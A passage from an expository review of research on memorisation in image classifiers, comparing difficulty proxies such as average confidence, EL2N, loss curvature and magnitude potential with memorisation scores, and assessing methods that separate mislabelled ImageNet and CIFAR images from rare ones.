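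The overlap at the top of the rankings is similar. For the tenth of images with the highest decay rates, the Jaccard similarity between ResNet-18 and DeiT-Small was 0.294 on the scans and 0.143 on the birds, against 0.053 by chance, so about 45% of ResNet-18's most forgotten scans and about 25% of its most forgotten birds were also among DeiT-Small's.

ResNet-18 also trained for more passes than DeiT-Small, which gave it more opportunities to forget an image. When Daga and Ramu cut all the records to the same length, correlations within architectures still differed from those between architectures. On the bird images, DeiT-Small also trained with smaller batches, so architecture may not be the only cause of the difference there.

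An earlier version of their paper reported that forgetting hardly repeats between runs, but this result came from an error in matching images between runs. Each run used a different random split of the data, and the analysis matched images by their position in the training set, so it mostly compared unrelated images. Matching them by file name raised the correlations from 0.002–0.137 to 0.35–0.53.

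Forgetting differs from memorisation in Feldman's sense. A network can memorise a mislabelled frog early on and never forget it, or repeatedly forget an image it would usually get right without training on it. The decay rate also describes the records poorly, because most forgotten images are soon relearned. It mainly separates images the network forgot at some point from those it never forgot. The study is useful here mainly for its design, which could be applied directly to memorisation scores.

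### Which images depend on the architecture

To find individual images on which architectures differ, Kwok and colleagues trained several ResNets and VGG networks (an older convolutional design without shortcut connections) of different widths and depths. For each CIFAR-10 training image, they tested whether its average difficulty differed between two networks by more than the variation between runs would explain.

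Many images passed this test. Switching from a ResNet to a VGG network produced more significant differences than making a ResNet deeper. Network size explained little of this, since some pairs of networks of similar size also differed clearly. The eight most sensitive images were enough to tell whether a new set of scores came from VGG-16 or ResNet-20, with no mistakes for most of the difficulty measures. Using the eight least sensitive images was no better than guessing.

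Kwok and colleagues conclude that most images' difficulty scores depend on the model. However, a significance test can detect a difference without showing that it is large. With enough runs, a difference of 0.01 between models in an image's score would be significant, though it would rarely move the image across a threshold. Their result is therefore compatible with the high overlap that Feldman and Zhang found between convolutional networks.

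ResNets and VGG networks are also fairly similar architectures. *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* (2021) measures difficulty by prediction depth, roughly the number of layers an image passes through before the network's prediction is settled. The ranking of images by difficulty was highly consistent across random initialisations and between similar architectures. The rankings from ResNet-18 and VGG-16 were closer to each other than to the ranking from a fully connected network, which has no built-in preference for local patterns.

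In experiments by Kwok and colleagues, the images most sensitive to architecture were visibly harder than the least sensitive ones. Hard images also make up most of any list of memorised images, because easy images have low memorisation scores in every network. A list made with ResNet-50 should be a good guide to which images another convolutional network of similar accuracy memorises. Nobody has yet published an image-by-image comparison showing how much of the list also applies to a vision transformer trained from scratch.

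## Whether cheap difficulty scores find the memorised images

Comparing memorisation in a ResNet and a vision transformer image by image takes hundreds or thousands of training runs for each network. Researchers without the compute for this often rank images by a difficulty score that takes only one or a few runs.

Jiang and colleagues call an easily computed difficulty score a proxy if it correlates well with a quantity that is much harder to compute, without being directly related to it mathematically. They call the score an approximation if it is designed to estimate that quantity. A proxy may rank the images almost correctly and still poorly indicate how many a network has memorised.

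### The scores and their costs

In the table, p is the set of probabilities that a network assigns to the labels, p(y) is the probability of the image's given label, ℓ is the loss, T is the number of passes through the training data, and E is an average over training runs.

| Score | Formula | What it measures | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-score | average over n of P(correct after training on n other images) | How predictable the label is from the rest of the dataset | 2,000 networks for each training-set size |
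| Average confidence | (1/T) Σₜ pₜ(y) | How early and how firmly the network learns the label | One run, with predictions saved after each pass |
| Forgetting events | number of times a correct prediction turns into a wrong one | How often the network loses a label it had learned | One run, with predictions saved during training |
| Prediction depth | first layer from which every nearest-neighbour vote matches the final prediction | How many layers the network needs to settle on a label | One trained network and a neighbour search at each layer |
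| GraNd | E‖∇_w ℓ‖ | How strongly the image pulls on the weights early in training | About ten runs of a few passes |
| EL2N | E‖p − y‖ | How far early predictions are from the given label | About ten runs of a few passes |
| Loss curvature | (1/nT) ΣₜΣᵢ‖∇ₓℓ(x + hvᵢ) − ∇ₓℓ(x)‖² | How sharply the loss bends when the pixels change | One run, with about ten extra gradient calculations per image and pass |
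| Holdout retraining | KL(p‖p′) + KL(p′‖p) | How much a prediction changes when the network trains on other images | One run and further training on held-out images |

Jiang and colleagues' consistency score, or C-score, measures how often networks predict an image's given label without having trained on that image. They trained networks on random subsets containing between 10% and 90% of a dataset, calculated this share for each subset size, and averaged over the sizes. They reused each network for many images, as in Feldman and Zhang's estimator.

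Average confidence is their main proxy for the C-score. Suppose that over five passes a network gives a sunflower's label the probabilities 0.2, 0.8, 1, 1 and 1, and gives the label of a frog marked "cat" the probabilities 0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9. The network ends up fitting both labels, but its average confidence is 0.8 for the sunflower and 0.3 for the frog. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) uses a similar score, the average loss over all passes. The loss is the negative logarithm of the same probability, so one very low probability affects average loss more than it affects average confidence.

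*An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning* (Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues, 2018) introduced forgetting events. An image has none if the network never learns it, or if the network learns it at once and never forgets it. A plain count of these events therefore gives the same value to some of the hardest and some of the easiest images.

*Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* measures an image's prediction depth by finding, after successive layers, the 30 training images with the most similar features and taking their most common label. The depth is the first layer from which that label always matches the network's final prediction. If the network trained on the frog labelled "cat", the most common label may be "frog" at early layers while the final prediction is "cat", so the depth is large. If the frog was left out of training, both may be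 "frog" from an early layer, so the depth is small. Prediction depth can therefore stand in for memorisation only on images that the network trained on.

EL2N measures the distance between a network's predicted probabilities and the given label, written as 1 for that label and 0 for the others. If a network gives a sunflower picture 0.7 for "sunflower" and 0.3 for "bee", the distance is √(0.3² + 0.3²) = 0.42. If it is certain of a wrong label, the distance is √2 = 1.41. Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021), in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, derived EL2N as a simpler version of GraNd, the size of the weight change that the image alone would cause. They first reported that GraNd worked even before training. *Does "Deep Learning on a Data Diet" reproduce?* (2023) found that this result did not hold up. A software bug had caused it, and Paul and colleagues corrected their paper.

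Holdout retraining trains the finished network further on new images and compares its predictions before (p) and after (p′). The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The idea is that a prediction should fade sooner if no other images support it.

### One minus the C-score

As Lukasik and colleagues point out, the C-score for a single training-set size is the out-of-sample accuracy in the memorisation score. For a network that interpolates, therefore,

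mem ≈ 1 − C

Jiang and colleagues computed their ImageNet C-scores at a single subset size, using only ResNet-50s trained on 70% of the data, as Feldman and Zhang did.

The full C-score is less directly related to the memorisation score, because it also includes much smaller training sets. Suppose that networks predict an image's label 10% of the time after training on a tenth of the dataset, 50% of the time with half of it and 90% of the time with nine tenths. The C-score over these three sizes is 0.5, but the memorisation score with nine tenths of the dataset is only 0.1.

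Jiang and colleagues averaged accuracy over several training-set sizes because, with a single size, many images have accuracies close to 0 or 1 and are hard to rank. On CIFAR-10, the averages were spread more evenly. This improves the ranking but blurs the division between images that a network must memorise and images that it need not.

The C-score also saves little computing time, unlike the proxies. Computing it requires training thousands of networks, and the same networks would provide the in-sample accuracies.

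### Why learning speed is a good proxy

A network should learn an image quickly if many other images support its label, because training on any of them moves the weights in a similar direction. The images it learns slowly should then be those whose labels are hard to predict from the rest of the dataset. Learning speed did not have to match the C-score, though, because it is measured while a network trains on the image, and the C-score uses networks that have not trained on it.

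Jiang and colleagues found that the rank correlation between average confidence and the C-score reached about 0.9 on CIFAR-10. Forgetting events correlated slightly less well and needed more training passes to reach their best correlation, because a network can forget an image only after learning it. Four scores based on how close an image's raw pixels are to those of other images correlated only weakly with the C-score, at most 0.15.

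Zhao and colleagues compared proxies with the memorisation score itself, on a convolutional network and two pretrained vision transformers for each dataset:

| Dataset and network | Average confidence | Average highest probability | Share of passes correct | Holdout retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | −0.80 | −0.76 | −0.71 | 0.67 |
| CIFAR-10, ViT-Small | −0.79 | −0.77 | −0.63 | 0.45 |
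| CIFAR-10, Swin-Tiny | −0.88 | −0.85 | −0.79 | 0.64 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | −0.91 | −0.87 | −0.89 | 0.62 |
| CIFAR-100, ViT-Small | −0.85 | −0.80 | −0.69 | 0.50 |
| CIFAR-100, Swin-Tiny | −0.90 | −0.86 | −0.78 | 0.52 |

The first three correlations are negative because a network is less confident during training about images that it has to memorise. Average confidence had the strongest correlation in every row. The score in the second column, the highest probability that the network gives to any label, is nearly as good. Much of the information therefore comes from how unsure the network is, even without checking its prediction against the given label.

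These are Spearman correlations, which depend only on the order of the images:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (N(N² − 1))

Here N is the number of images and d is the difference between an image's positions in the two rankings. The formula also gives the typical size of d. For 50,000 images, the root-mean-square difference is about 6,100 places at a correlation of 0.91, 9,400 at 0.79 and 15,100 at 0.45, compared with 20,400 for unrelated rankings. Some of these differences don't matter, because many images have memorisation scores so close to 0 that their order is mostly noise. But even the best proxy in the table can't reliably pick out a few hundred images from the top of the memorisation ranking.

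### The end of training is too late

Average confidence requires saving the network's predictions throughout training. *Generalization in Neural Networks Through the Lens of Magnitude Potential* (Torkamani, Gouk and Sarkar, 2026) proposes a more convenient score that can be computed from a finished network. The score compares how well other images in an image's class represent it with how well the whole dataset does.

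Each image becomes a point whose coordinates are the network's outputs just before it turns them into probabilities. The magnitude potential of a point z with respect to a set of points X is

M(z, X) = Σ w(x) e^(−t·d(x, z))

where the sum runs over the points x in X, d is the distance between two points and t sets how quickly the contribution of a point fades with distance. The weights w make the potential exactly 1 at every point of X. Points in a dense cluster share the work of reaching 1, so each gets a small weight, while an isolated point gets a large one. A few unusual images can therefore count for something beside hundreds of typical ones. The score is the potential with respect to the image's own class divided by the potential with respect to all classes, leaving out the image itself. A low ratio means that images from other classes lie nearby.

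Torkamani and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to 100% training accuracy on CIFAR-100 and compared several scores with Feldman and Zhang's memorisation scores. They also counted how many of the 500 most memorised images were in each score's top 500, where chance would give about five.

| Score from the finished network | Rank correlation | Found among the top 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | −0.507 | 19 |
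| Cross-entropy loss | 0.507 | 19 |
| Margin between the outputs | −0.655 | 18 |
| Entropy of the probabilities | 0.661 | 19 |
| Magnitude potential ratio, t = 0.2 | −0.763 | 88 |

The first two rows match because the network fits every label, so its highest probability is the one it gives to the image's label. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, so both scores rank the images identically.

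The magnitude potential ratio is clearly the best of these scores, though its correlation varied from 0.620 to 0.763 over five values of t, and someone without memorisation scores would have no direct way to tell which t is best. Perfect overlap with the 500 most memorised images may be too much to expect, since many images have memorisation scores near 1 and small errors decide which of them make the top 500, but the ratio finds fewer than a fifth of the 500.

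The table also helps to explain why average confidence works. On ResNet-50 and CIFAR-100, Zhao and colleagues found a correlation of −0.91 between average confidence and the same memorisation scores. For the probability of the given label at the end of training, the correlation is only −0.507. By then the network is confident about almost every training image, whether it memorised the label or learned it from similar images. The difference between the two kinds of image shows earlier, while the network is still learning them.

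### Loss curvature

In the concentric-circles example, the smaller network learned isolated points as exceptions, each with its own patch. The loss should change sharply near such a point, because a small step leads out of the patch. This suggests another way to find memorised images, which Garg, Ravikumar and Roy (2023) tested on photographs in *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples*. They changed every pixel by a tiny amount, up or down at random, and recorded how much the gradient of the loss changed. They used ten random patterns and averaged the results over all passes through the training data.

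Averaging over passes also matters for curvature. Once a ResNet-18 has fitted its training images, further training makes it increasingly confident about them, so small pixel changes hardly affect the loss and the curvature around those images falls.

Garg and colleagues report a cosine similarity of 0.82 between curvature and Feldman and Zhang's memorisation scores on CIFAR-100, and 0.72 on ImageNet. These numbers look comparable to the correlations above, but they mean something else. For two lists of scores a and b,

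cosine similarity = Σab / √(Σa² · Σb²)

The similarity is calculated without subtracting each list's average, so two lists of positive numbers always have a positive similarity. Even a useless score that gave every image the same positive value would have a similarity of at least √m with the memorisation scores, where m is the average memorisation score. For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, m should be about 0.27, which gives a similarity of at least 0.52. Curvature's 0.82 is higher, but it is much weaker evidence than a correlation of 0.82 would be.

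For the 5,000 CIFAR-100 images with the highest memorisation scores, the similarity rises to 0.90, which Garg and colleagues present as an even better match. But if those memorisation scores all lie between 0.8 and 1, the useless score would have a similarity of at least 0.99, so 0.90 is not evidence that curvature ranks these images correctly.

Curvature and the memorisation score disagree partly because curvature picks out duplicate images with conflicting labels, which did not stand out in Feldman and Zhang's scores. When Garg and colleagues trained without weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, the similarity between the two scores on CIFAR-100 fell to 0.73. Of the 60 images with the highest curvature in that setting, 36 were such duplicates, for example the same photograph under both "girl" and "baby". On ImageNet, they made up 45 of the top 100.

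To see how this can happen, suppose the two copies are identical, so a network must predict the same label for both. When a 70% subset contains both, the network predicts each label half the time. The "girl" copy's in-sample accuracy is then 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.65. When only the "girl" copy is missing, the network predicts "baby". If it predicts "girl" half the time when both are missing, the out-of-sample accuracy is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. The memorisation score is therefore 0.65 − 0.15 = 0.50, well below the top of the list. Curvature can still be extreme, because the two labels push the network's prediction in opposite directions at the same point.

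*Unveiling Privacy, Memorization, and Input Curvature Links* (2024) proves one theorem that relates curvature to memorisation and another that relates it to differential privacy. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, study curvature with respect to the network's weights instead of the pixels. They argue that each memorised image has sharp curvature in its own direction, so high curvature is a sign of memorisation for a single image but not for an average over many images, where the peaks disappear. In the last layer of a vision transformer trained on ImageNet with 10% random labels, the tenth of directions with the highest average curvature responded more than twice as strongly to correctly labelled images as to memorised ones.

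*Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) applies the pixel version to image generators. A growing difference between curvature on training and validation images shows when the model as a whole starts to memorise. But an individual image's curvature does not reflect how many copies of it the training set contains.

### One peak where the memorisation score has two

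Lukasik and colleagues tested whether proxies for the memorisation score would have led them to the same conclusions about model size. They computed average confidence and prediction depth for CIFAR-100 images in ResNets of different depths. The distribution of memorisation scores has two peaks, near 0 and 1, while that of average confidence has one, with most images at high values. Prediction depth also has a single peak, although its correlation with the memorisation score is above 0.7 for every ResNet they compared.

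A high correlation is compatible with a completely different distribution, as an invented example with five images shows:

| Image | Memorisation score | One minus average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| B | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| D | 0.92 | 0.38 |
| E | 0.98 | 0.46 |

Both scores rank the images in the same order, so their rank correlation is 1. At a threshold of 0.25, the network has memorised two images according to the memorisation score and three according to the proxy. At a threshold of 0.5, the counts are two and zero. The memorisation score has a wide gap between C and D, while the proxy has no unusual gap there. If image C had a memorisation score of 0.60 in another network, the order would not change, but that network would have memorised three images instead of two.

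The gap between training and test accuracy in a single run estimates the average memorisation score. If every score were either 0 or 1, the gap would also be the share of memorised images, and one could convert the proxy's values into scores by assigning 1 to that share of images at the top of its ranking and 0 to the rest. For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, a gap of 27 points would mean about 13,500 memorised images. Feldman and Zhang counted 18,099 with scores above 0.25, which is higher because many scores lie between 0 and 1.

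The proxies also change less than memorisation scores when the network grows. Between ResNet-8 and ResNet-56, a noticeable share of images go from a low memorisation score to a much higher one, while few images change much in average confidence or prediction depth. Prediction depth usually stayed about the same at every network size for the sunflower images that Lukasik and colleagues used to illustrate memorisation trajectories.

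Average confidence does not reliably identify memorised images, partly because it does not separate in-sample from out-of-sample accuracy. For example, ResNet-8 might never fit a particular image, so its memorisation score for that image is near 0. ResNet-56 might fit the same image late in training but fail to predict its label when the image is left out of the training set, so its score is near 1. Average confidence might be 0.05 in ResNet-8 and 0.3 in ResNet-56. These values correctly show that the image is hard for both networks, but only ResNet-56 has memorised it. A researcher who took low confidence as a sign of memorisation would conclude that ResNet-8 had memorised the image more.

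ResNet-8 fits only two thirds of its training images. In a network like that, this error could affect thousands of images, which would make even the ranking unreliable.

### Uses for a ranking

Several tasks, including pruning (removing images that a network can do without), need only a roughly correct ranking of images. Paul and colleagues removed the half of CIFAR-10 with the lowest EL2N scores without lowering test accuracy. On CIFAR-100, removing a quarter of the images lowered accuracy by at most about one percentage point. Scores from one architecture also worked for pruning the training set of another. This fits Jiang and colleagues' finding that C-scores from an Inception network had rank correlations above 0.91 with those from ResNet-18 and two VGG networks.

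Unlearning can also work with a ranking alone. The method that Zhao and colleagues study divides the images to be removed into groups with low, medium and high memorisation and processes the groups one after another, so a proxy only has to put most images in the right group. On CIFAR-100, one of the strongest unlearning algorithms worked best with groups from holdout retraining, although average confidence correlates more strongly with the memorisation score. But the proxy also determined which 3,000 images the algorithm had to remove, so the two tests were not equally hard. On CIFAR-10, a ViT-Small retrained without the chosen images labelled 94% of them correctly when they were chosen by average confidence and 89% when they were chosen by holdout retraining.

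Researchers can also use a ranking to choose the images for which they estimate memorisation scores. *Anatomy of a failure* does this for scientific images, estimating memorisation only for the hardest 5% of the training set and treating the rest as not memorised. The share of memorised images this misses depends on the dataset. ResNet-50 memorises 36% of CIFAR-100 at a threshold of 0.25, so the hardest 5% would include at most about one in seven of its memorised images.

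Counting memorised images and measuring how memorisation changes with model size or training method both require the memorisation score itself. *Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores* (2025) notes that the raw values of different proxies are not comparable, because each has its own scale. Even a single proxy can mislead when comparing two networks. Average confidence, for example, rises if a network learns everything faster, even if its memorisation scores stay the same.

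## Whether mislabelled images can be told apart from rare ones

Someone cleaning a dataset cannot tell from the memorisation score alone whether to keep, relabel or drop an image. A view of a runway from a cockpit, correctly labelled "airplane", and a frog labelled "cat" can both score near 1, but they would want to keep the first and relabel the second, and would drop a picture that shows none of the dataset's classes.

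As Feldman argued, a learning algorithm cannot tell a mislabelled image from a rare one when no other image in the dataset resembles it. But many mislabelled images do resemble correctly labelled ones, and several methods try to use this resemblance by adding a second measurement to the score.

### How many labels are wrong

Northcutt and colleagues' estimate that about 6% of ImageNet labels are wrong counts only errors among images that an algorithm had flagged. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026), Volkov, Kisel and colleagues relabelled all 50,000 validation images. Seven trained annotators worked through groups of related classes and drew a box around every object that stood out at first sight. They could also consult the predictions of several models. Volkov and colleagues found that about 12% of the original labels are wrong and that 33.3% of the images have more than one valid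 label.

Nearly a third of the wrong labels have no correct replacement, because the 1,886 images they belong to show nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. Other errors are subtle, such as a sidewinder labelled "Saharan horned viper". The two snakes look almost identical to a non-expert, and the annotators confirmed the error only by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

Careful relabellings still disagree. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) compares this relabelling with ReaL, an earlier one in which people accepted or rejected classes that models had proposed. Excluding the 2% of images on which the annotators were unsure, Guo finds that 11.1% of the original labels are wrong according to the new relabelling and 15.7% according to ReaL. The two agree on only 86% of the images about whether the original label is right.

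CIFAR-10 is much cleaner. CIFAR-10H contains about 50 human votes on each test image, and the most common vote differs from the CIFAR-10 label for 0.8% of the images.

CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N contain new labels for the CIFAR training images, collected from new annotators. Researchers train networks on these labels and treat the original ones as correct. In *Fisher Rank Inflation*, Bathula and Joshi (2026) use a version of CIFAR-10N that favours wrong answers where annotators disagreed. In their sample, 39.7% of the labels differ from the originals, but this is not the error rate of CIFAR-10 itself, because the version they used is deliberately noisy.

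The ImageNet and CIFAR-10H figures come from validation and test images. Volkov and colleagues make no claim about ImageNet's training set, whose images differ somewhat from the validation images. The share of wrong labels among memorised images is therefore less certain.

### Forgetting during further training

In *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022) measure how long a network retains an image's label once it stops training on that image:

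1. Split the training set at random into two halves.
2. Train a network on the first half until it fits every label. An image's learning time is the first pass after which the network always predicts its given label.
3. Continue training the same network on the second half only.
4. An image's forgetting time is the first pass of this second stage after which the network never predicts its given label again.

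The second half contains many frogs labelled "frog". Training on them pushes the network towards "frog" for the mislabelled frog too, so it soon forgets "cat". If the second half contains nothing like the cockpit photograph, training does little to push the network away from "airplane", and it forgets that label slowly. Maini and colleagues prove a version of this for a linear model, which forgets the wrong label while it still predicts the rare image correctly. If training continues indefinitely, the model forgets the rare image too.

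The method resembles holdout retraining, one of the proxies for the memorisation score, but uses a normal learning rate. With a very low rate, a large network can learn the second half of the training data without forgetting the first, and with a very high rate it may forget everything.

To test the method, Maini and colleagues changed 10% of the labels at random and measured how well several scores identified the changed ones. The table gives each score's AUC, the chance that it ranks a random mislabelled image as more suspicious than a random correctly labelled one. Guessing gives 0.5. Imagenette is a small subset of ImageNet, and EMNIST extends MNIST to handwritten letters.

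| Dataset | Learning time | Average accuracy while learning | Average confidence while learning | Forgetting time | Learning and forgetting combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette | 0.834 | 0.912 | 0.786 | 0.931 | 0.957 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.740 | 0.900 | 0.947 | 0.938 | 0.958 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.700 | 0.899 | 0.860 | 0.865 | 0.926 |
| MNIST | 0.973 | 0.998 | 0.965 | 0.997 | 0.998 |
| EMNIST | 0.987 | 0.990 | 0.984 | 0.987 | 0.997 |

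In Maini and colleagues' results, forgetting time beats the alternatives only on Imagenette, although they write that it does so on every dataset. Average confidence does slightly better on CIFAR-10, and average accuracy does clearly better on CIFAR-100. The combined ranking is the best or joint best on every dataset, so forgetting time is more useful as an addition to learning speed than as a replacement for it.

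Even an AUC of 0.938 leaves many false alarms. In this experiment, half of CIFAR-10 contains 2,500 mislabelled images and 22,500 correctly labelled ones. On average, 6.2% of the correctly labelled images, or about 1,400, rank as more suspicious than a given mislabelled image. The AUC cannot show whether most of these are rare images. If they are, the method has not solved the problem of telling mislabelled images from rare ones.

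In a separate experiment on rare images, Maini and colleagues trained a network to sort CIFAR-100 images into 20 broad groups of five classes each. Within every group, the five classes had 500, 250, 125, 64 and 32 images. The researchers repeated the experiment 20 times, each time choosing at random which classes were small. The network took longer to learn images from the smaller classes, but forgetting time hardly depended on class size. Among images that the network learns late, those it forgets early are probably mislabelled, while those it retains are more likely to be rare.

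However, even the smallest class had about 16 images in each half, so the second stage of training still reinforced its label. An image that is the only one of its kind gets no such reinforcement. Maini and colleagues included very rare images in an artificial dataset and in their linear model, but the mislabelled examples there always came from common groups. If the cockpit photograph itself were labelled "ship", the second half would contain no similar images with the correct label, and the network should forget the wrong label as slowly as a correct one.

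Correctly labelled images can also be among the first that a network forgets. When Maini and colleagues trained a network to distinguish horses from airplanes in CIFAR-10, it quickly forgot horses against blue backgrounds and airplanes against green ones. They present this as a way to discover that a network relies on the background, but a search for wrong labels based on early forgetting would flag these images by mistake. Early forgetting shows that a label conflicts with what the network learned from other images, and a wrong label is only one possible reason for the conflict.

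### Controls with hard, correctly labelled images

A detector that works only because mislabelled images are hard would flag rare images too. Bathula and Joshi tested their own method for this weakness. It uses the gradient of each image's loss, which describes how the image would change the weights of the network's last layer. Images of typical frogs pull the weights in similar directions, while images with random wrong labels pull in unusual ones. The effective rank measures how many directions the gradients spread over:

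effective rank = exp(−Σ pₖ log pₖ)

where pₖ is the share of the variation among the gradients that lies in direction k. If the variation is spread equally over four directions, the effective rank is 4. If 97% lies in one direction and 1% in each of the other three, it is only 1.18. An image's contribution is the effective rank of all the gradients minus the effective rank without that image's gradient, so it requires no retraining.

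Bathula and Joshi trained networks on 20,000 images, usually with half of the labels replaced at random. The effective rank rose while the networks were memorising the wrong labels and fell afterwards. At the peak, they ranked 2,048 of the images by contribution:

| Dataset and network | Wrong labels overall | Wrong labels in the top 100 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional network | about 50% | 96.2% | 0.683 |
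| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | about 50% | 95.0% | 0.681 |
| CIFAR-10, vision transformer | about 50% | 69.2% | 0.601 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | about 50% | 92.2% | 0.806 |
| CIFAR-10N, ResNet-18 | 39.7% | 94.4% | 0.608 |

The top of the ranking is very reliable for the convolutional networks, but the rest is less reliable. About 813 of the 2,048 CIFAR-10N images have wrong labels, so the top 100 contains only about one in nine of the mislabelled images. Bathula and Joshi note that in some settings, loss or confidence can separate mislabelled images from the others better than this ranking does across the whole set.

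As a control, Bathula and Joshi compared three groups of CIFAR-10 images in ResNet-18: correctly labelled images with a low loss, correctly labelled images with the highest losses, and mislabelled images that the network had already fitted. Mislabelled images made up about 96% of the 100 highest-scoring images over three runs. Their average contribution was 0.0751, compared with 0.0046 for the low-loss images and slightly below zero for the high-loss ones. Bathula and Joshi conclude that their score detects memorised wrong labels rather than difficulty.

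The control shows that the score doesn't simply rank images by their loss. It is less informative about rare images, because a high loss means the network has not yet fitted the image. Once a network has memorised the cockpit photograph, the photograph's loss is low, and no group in the control isolates such images. A better comparison would set memorised mislabelled images against memorised rare ones, with the rare ones chosen by their memorisation scores on a clean dataset.

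Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) address the same weakness in *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images*. The entropy of a network's predictions, H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ, is high when the network is unsure, and it can stay high through training for both mislabelled images and hard, correctly labelled ones. Li, Zheng and colleagues therefore make the entropy positive when the network's top prediction matches the given label and negative when it does not, and add up the values over all passes. If the network gives three classes the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.90, which counts as +0.90 if the given label is the first class and as −0.90 otherwise.

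Suppose that a hard, correctly labelled image scores −0.9, −0.8, +0.6, +0.4 and +0.2 over five passes. Its total is only −0.5 because the network learns to predict its label. A mislabelled image that scores −0.9, −0.9, −0.8, −0.8 and −0.7 has a total of −4.1. Li and colleagues label some training images as an invented class and use the average of their totals as the threshold.

They tested the method mainly on medical images. On a set of about 10,000 skin photographs with 10% wrong labels, chosen to resemble the mistakes of a trained classifier, the signed score reached an F1 of 47.8%. The best of ten other methods reached 43.0%, and entropy without the sign 35.3%. F1 combines the share of flagged images that are mislabelled with the share of mislabelled images that the method flags:

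F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A method would get an F1 of 48% if about half of its flags were wrong and it missed about half of the errors. The sign clearly helps, but F1 treats all false alarms alike, so it does not show how many of them are rare images. A rare image that the network fits only in the last few passes would have a strongly negative total, just like a mislabelled one. The total also gives little weight to confident disagreement with the label. If the network is almost certain that the frog labelled "cat" is a frog, the entropy is near zero and adds almost nothing to the total.

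### The mix among the hardest images

Without a reliable way to separate the two kinds, it helps to know how common each is among the images that networks find hardest. Guo measured this on ImageNet's relabelled validation set with 66 classifiers trained on ImageNet labels, and with other sets of models:

| Validation images | Share of all images | Wrong labels among them |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 11.1% |
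| Misclassified by one ResNet-50 | about 25% | 28% |
| Misclassified by four chosen models | 10.8% | 41.4% |
| Misclassified by all 66 classifiers | 3.8% | 61% |

The share of wrong labels rises by a factor of about 1.4 each time the share of remaining images halves. Of the images that all 66 classifiers miss, 26% have a correct label but show several labelled objects, and only 11% show a single, correctly labelled object.

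This modifies Meding and colleagues' finding that wrong labels explain only a small part of the images that every model misses. They used 11 to 13 models, so the group of images that all the models missed was larger and less extreme. The newer relabelling also finds more errors.

These results come from validation images, which none of the classifiers had trained on. If the training images contain a similar mix, most of the images that one ResNet-50 has to memorise are correctly labelled, so deleting them would mainly remove good data. Most of the images that every network has to memorise would be mislabelled, but deleting them would still remove about two correctly labelled images for every three mislabelled ones, and would leave about four-fifths of the wrong labels in the training set.

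A simple ranking finds mislabelled images almost as well as requiring every classifier to fail. When Guo ranked the images by the 66 classifiers' average probability for the given label and took the same number from the bottom, 58% had wrong labels. Even on CIFAR-10, which has a low error rate, about half the images left by the strictest tests with accurate classifiers had wrong labels, though these tests left only 13 to 36 images.

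Having people check the remaining images probably helps a lot. For ImageNet-A, a test set of images that ResNet-50 networks got wrong, annotators kept only clear pictures of single objects. An annotator working for Guo judged 10% of the labels in a sample to be wrong, without seeing any model predictions. That is no more than in ImageNet as a whole. The estimate is rough because it covers only the 140 of 200 images that the annotator could decide on.

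### Rising scores as a warning sign

Lukasik and colleagues suggest that a group of images may have poor labels if its average memorisation score rises as networks grow. Many correctly labelled images also have rising scores, so a stricter detector would be limited to images that the smaller network already fits.

That detector would flag ambiguous images such as the willow tree, but it should seldom flag plainly wrong labels, because even a small network rarely predicts them unless it has trained on the image. One image in Lukasik and colleagues' paper is labelled "sunflower", but when it is left out of training, ResNet-20 classifies it as a television 75% of the time and ResNet-110 does so 71% of the time. ResNet-20 predicts "sunflower" in at most about 6% of these runs, so once a network of that size fits the image, the score can barely rise any further, and the stricter detector would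 miss the error.

The proposal still needs a test with known wrong labels, either random ones or those of CIFAR-100N, to measure how often images with rising scores are mislabelled rather than rare but correctly labelled. The test should also check whether the trajectory improves on the score from the largest network alone. The proposal requires training 2,800 networks, 400 at each of seven sizes, whereas second-split forgetting can score every image with two runs, one starting from each half of the data.

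### Random flips and natural errors

Much of the evidence for these detectors comes from labels that researchers changed at random. A random change is as likely to affect a typical frog as an unusual one, and usually gives it an implausible label such as "truck". People more often make mistakes like the one with the sidewinder, where the image is hard and the wrong label is plausible. All the AUCs in the table for second-split forgetting come from random changes, so they may overstate how well the method detects natural errors.

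Two of the methods have been tested on both randomly changed labels and human labelling errors. With Bathula and Joshi's score on ResNet-18, wrong labels made up 95.0% of the top 100 images for random changes and 94.4% for human errors. The AUC, which measures the whole ranking, fell more, from 0.681 to 0.608.

Li and colleagues report an F1 of 81.4% on the human errors in CIFAR-100N, compared with 79.2% for the next best method. On chest X-rays, where they compared labels taken from medical reports with the majority vote of five radiologists, the figures were 83.6% and 80.3%. The signed score therefore still outperforms other methods on natural errors. The high values themselves are less informative, because F1 depends on how common errors are. Flagging every image gives an F1 of 18% when a tenth of the labels are wrong and 67% when half are.

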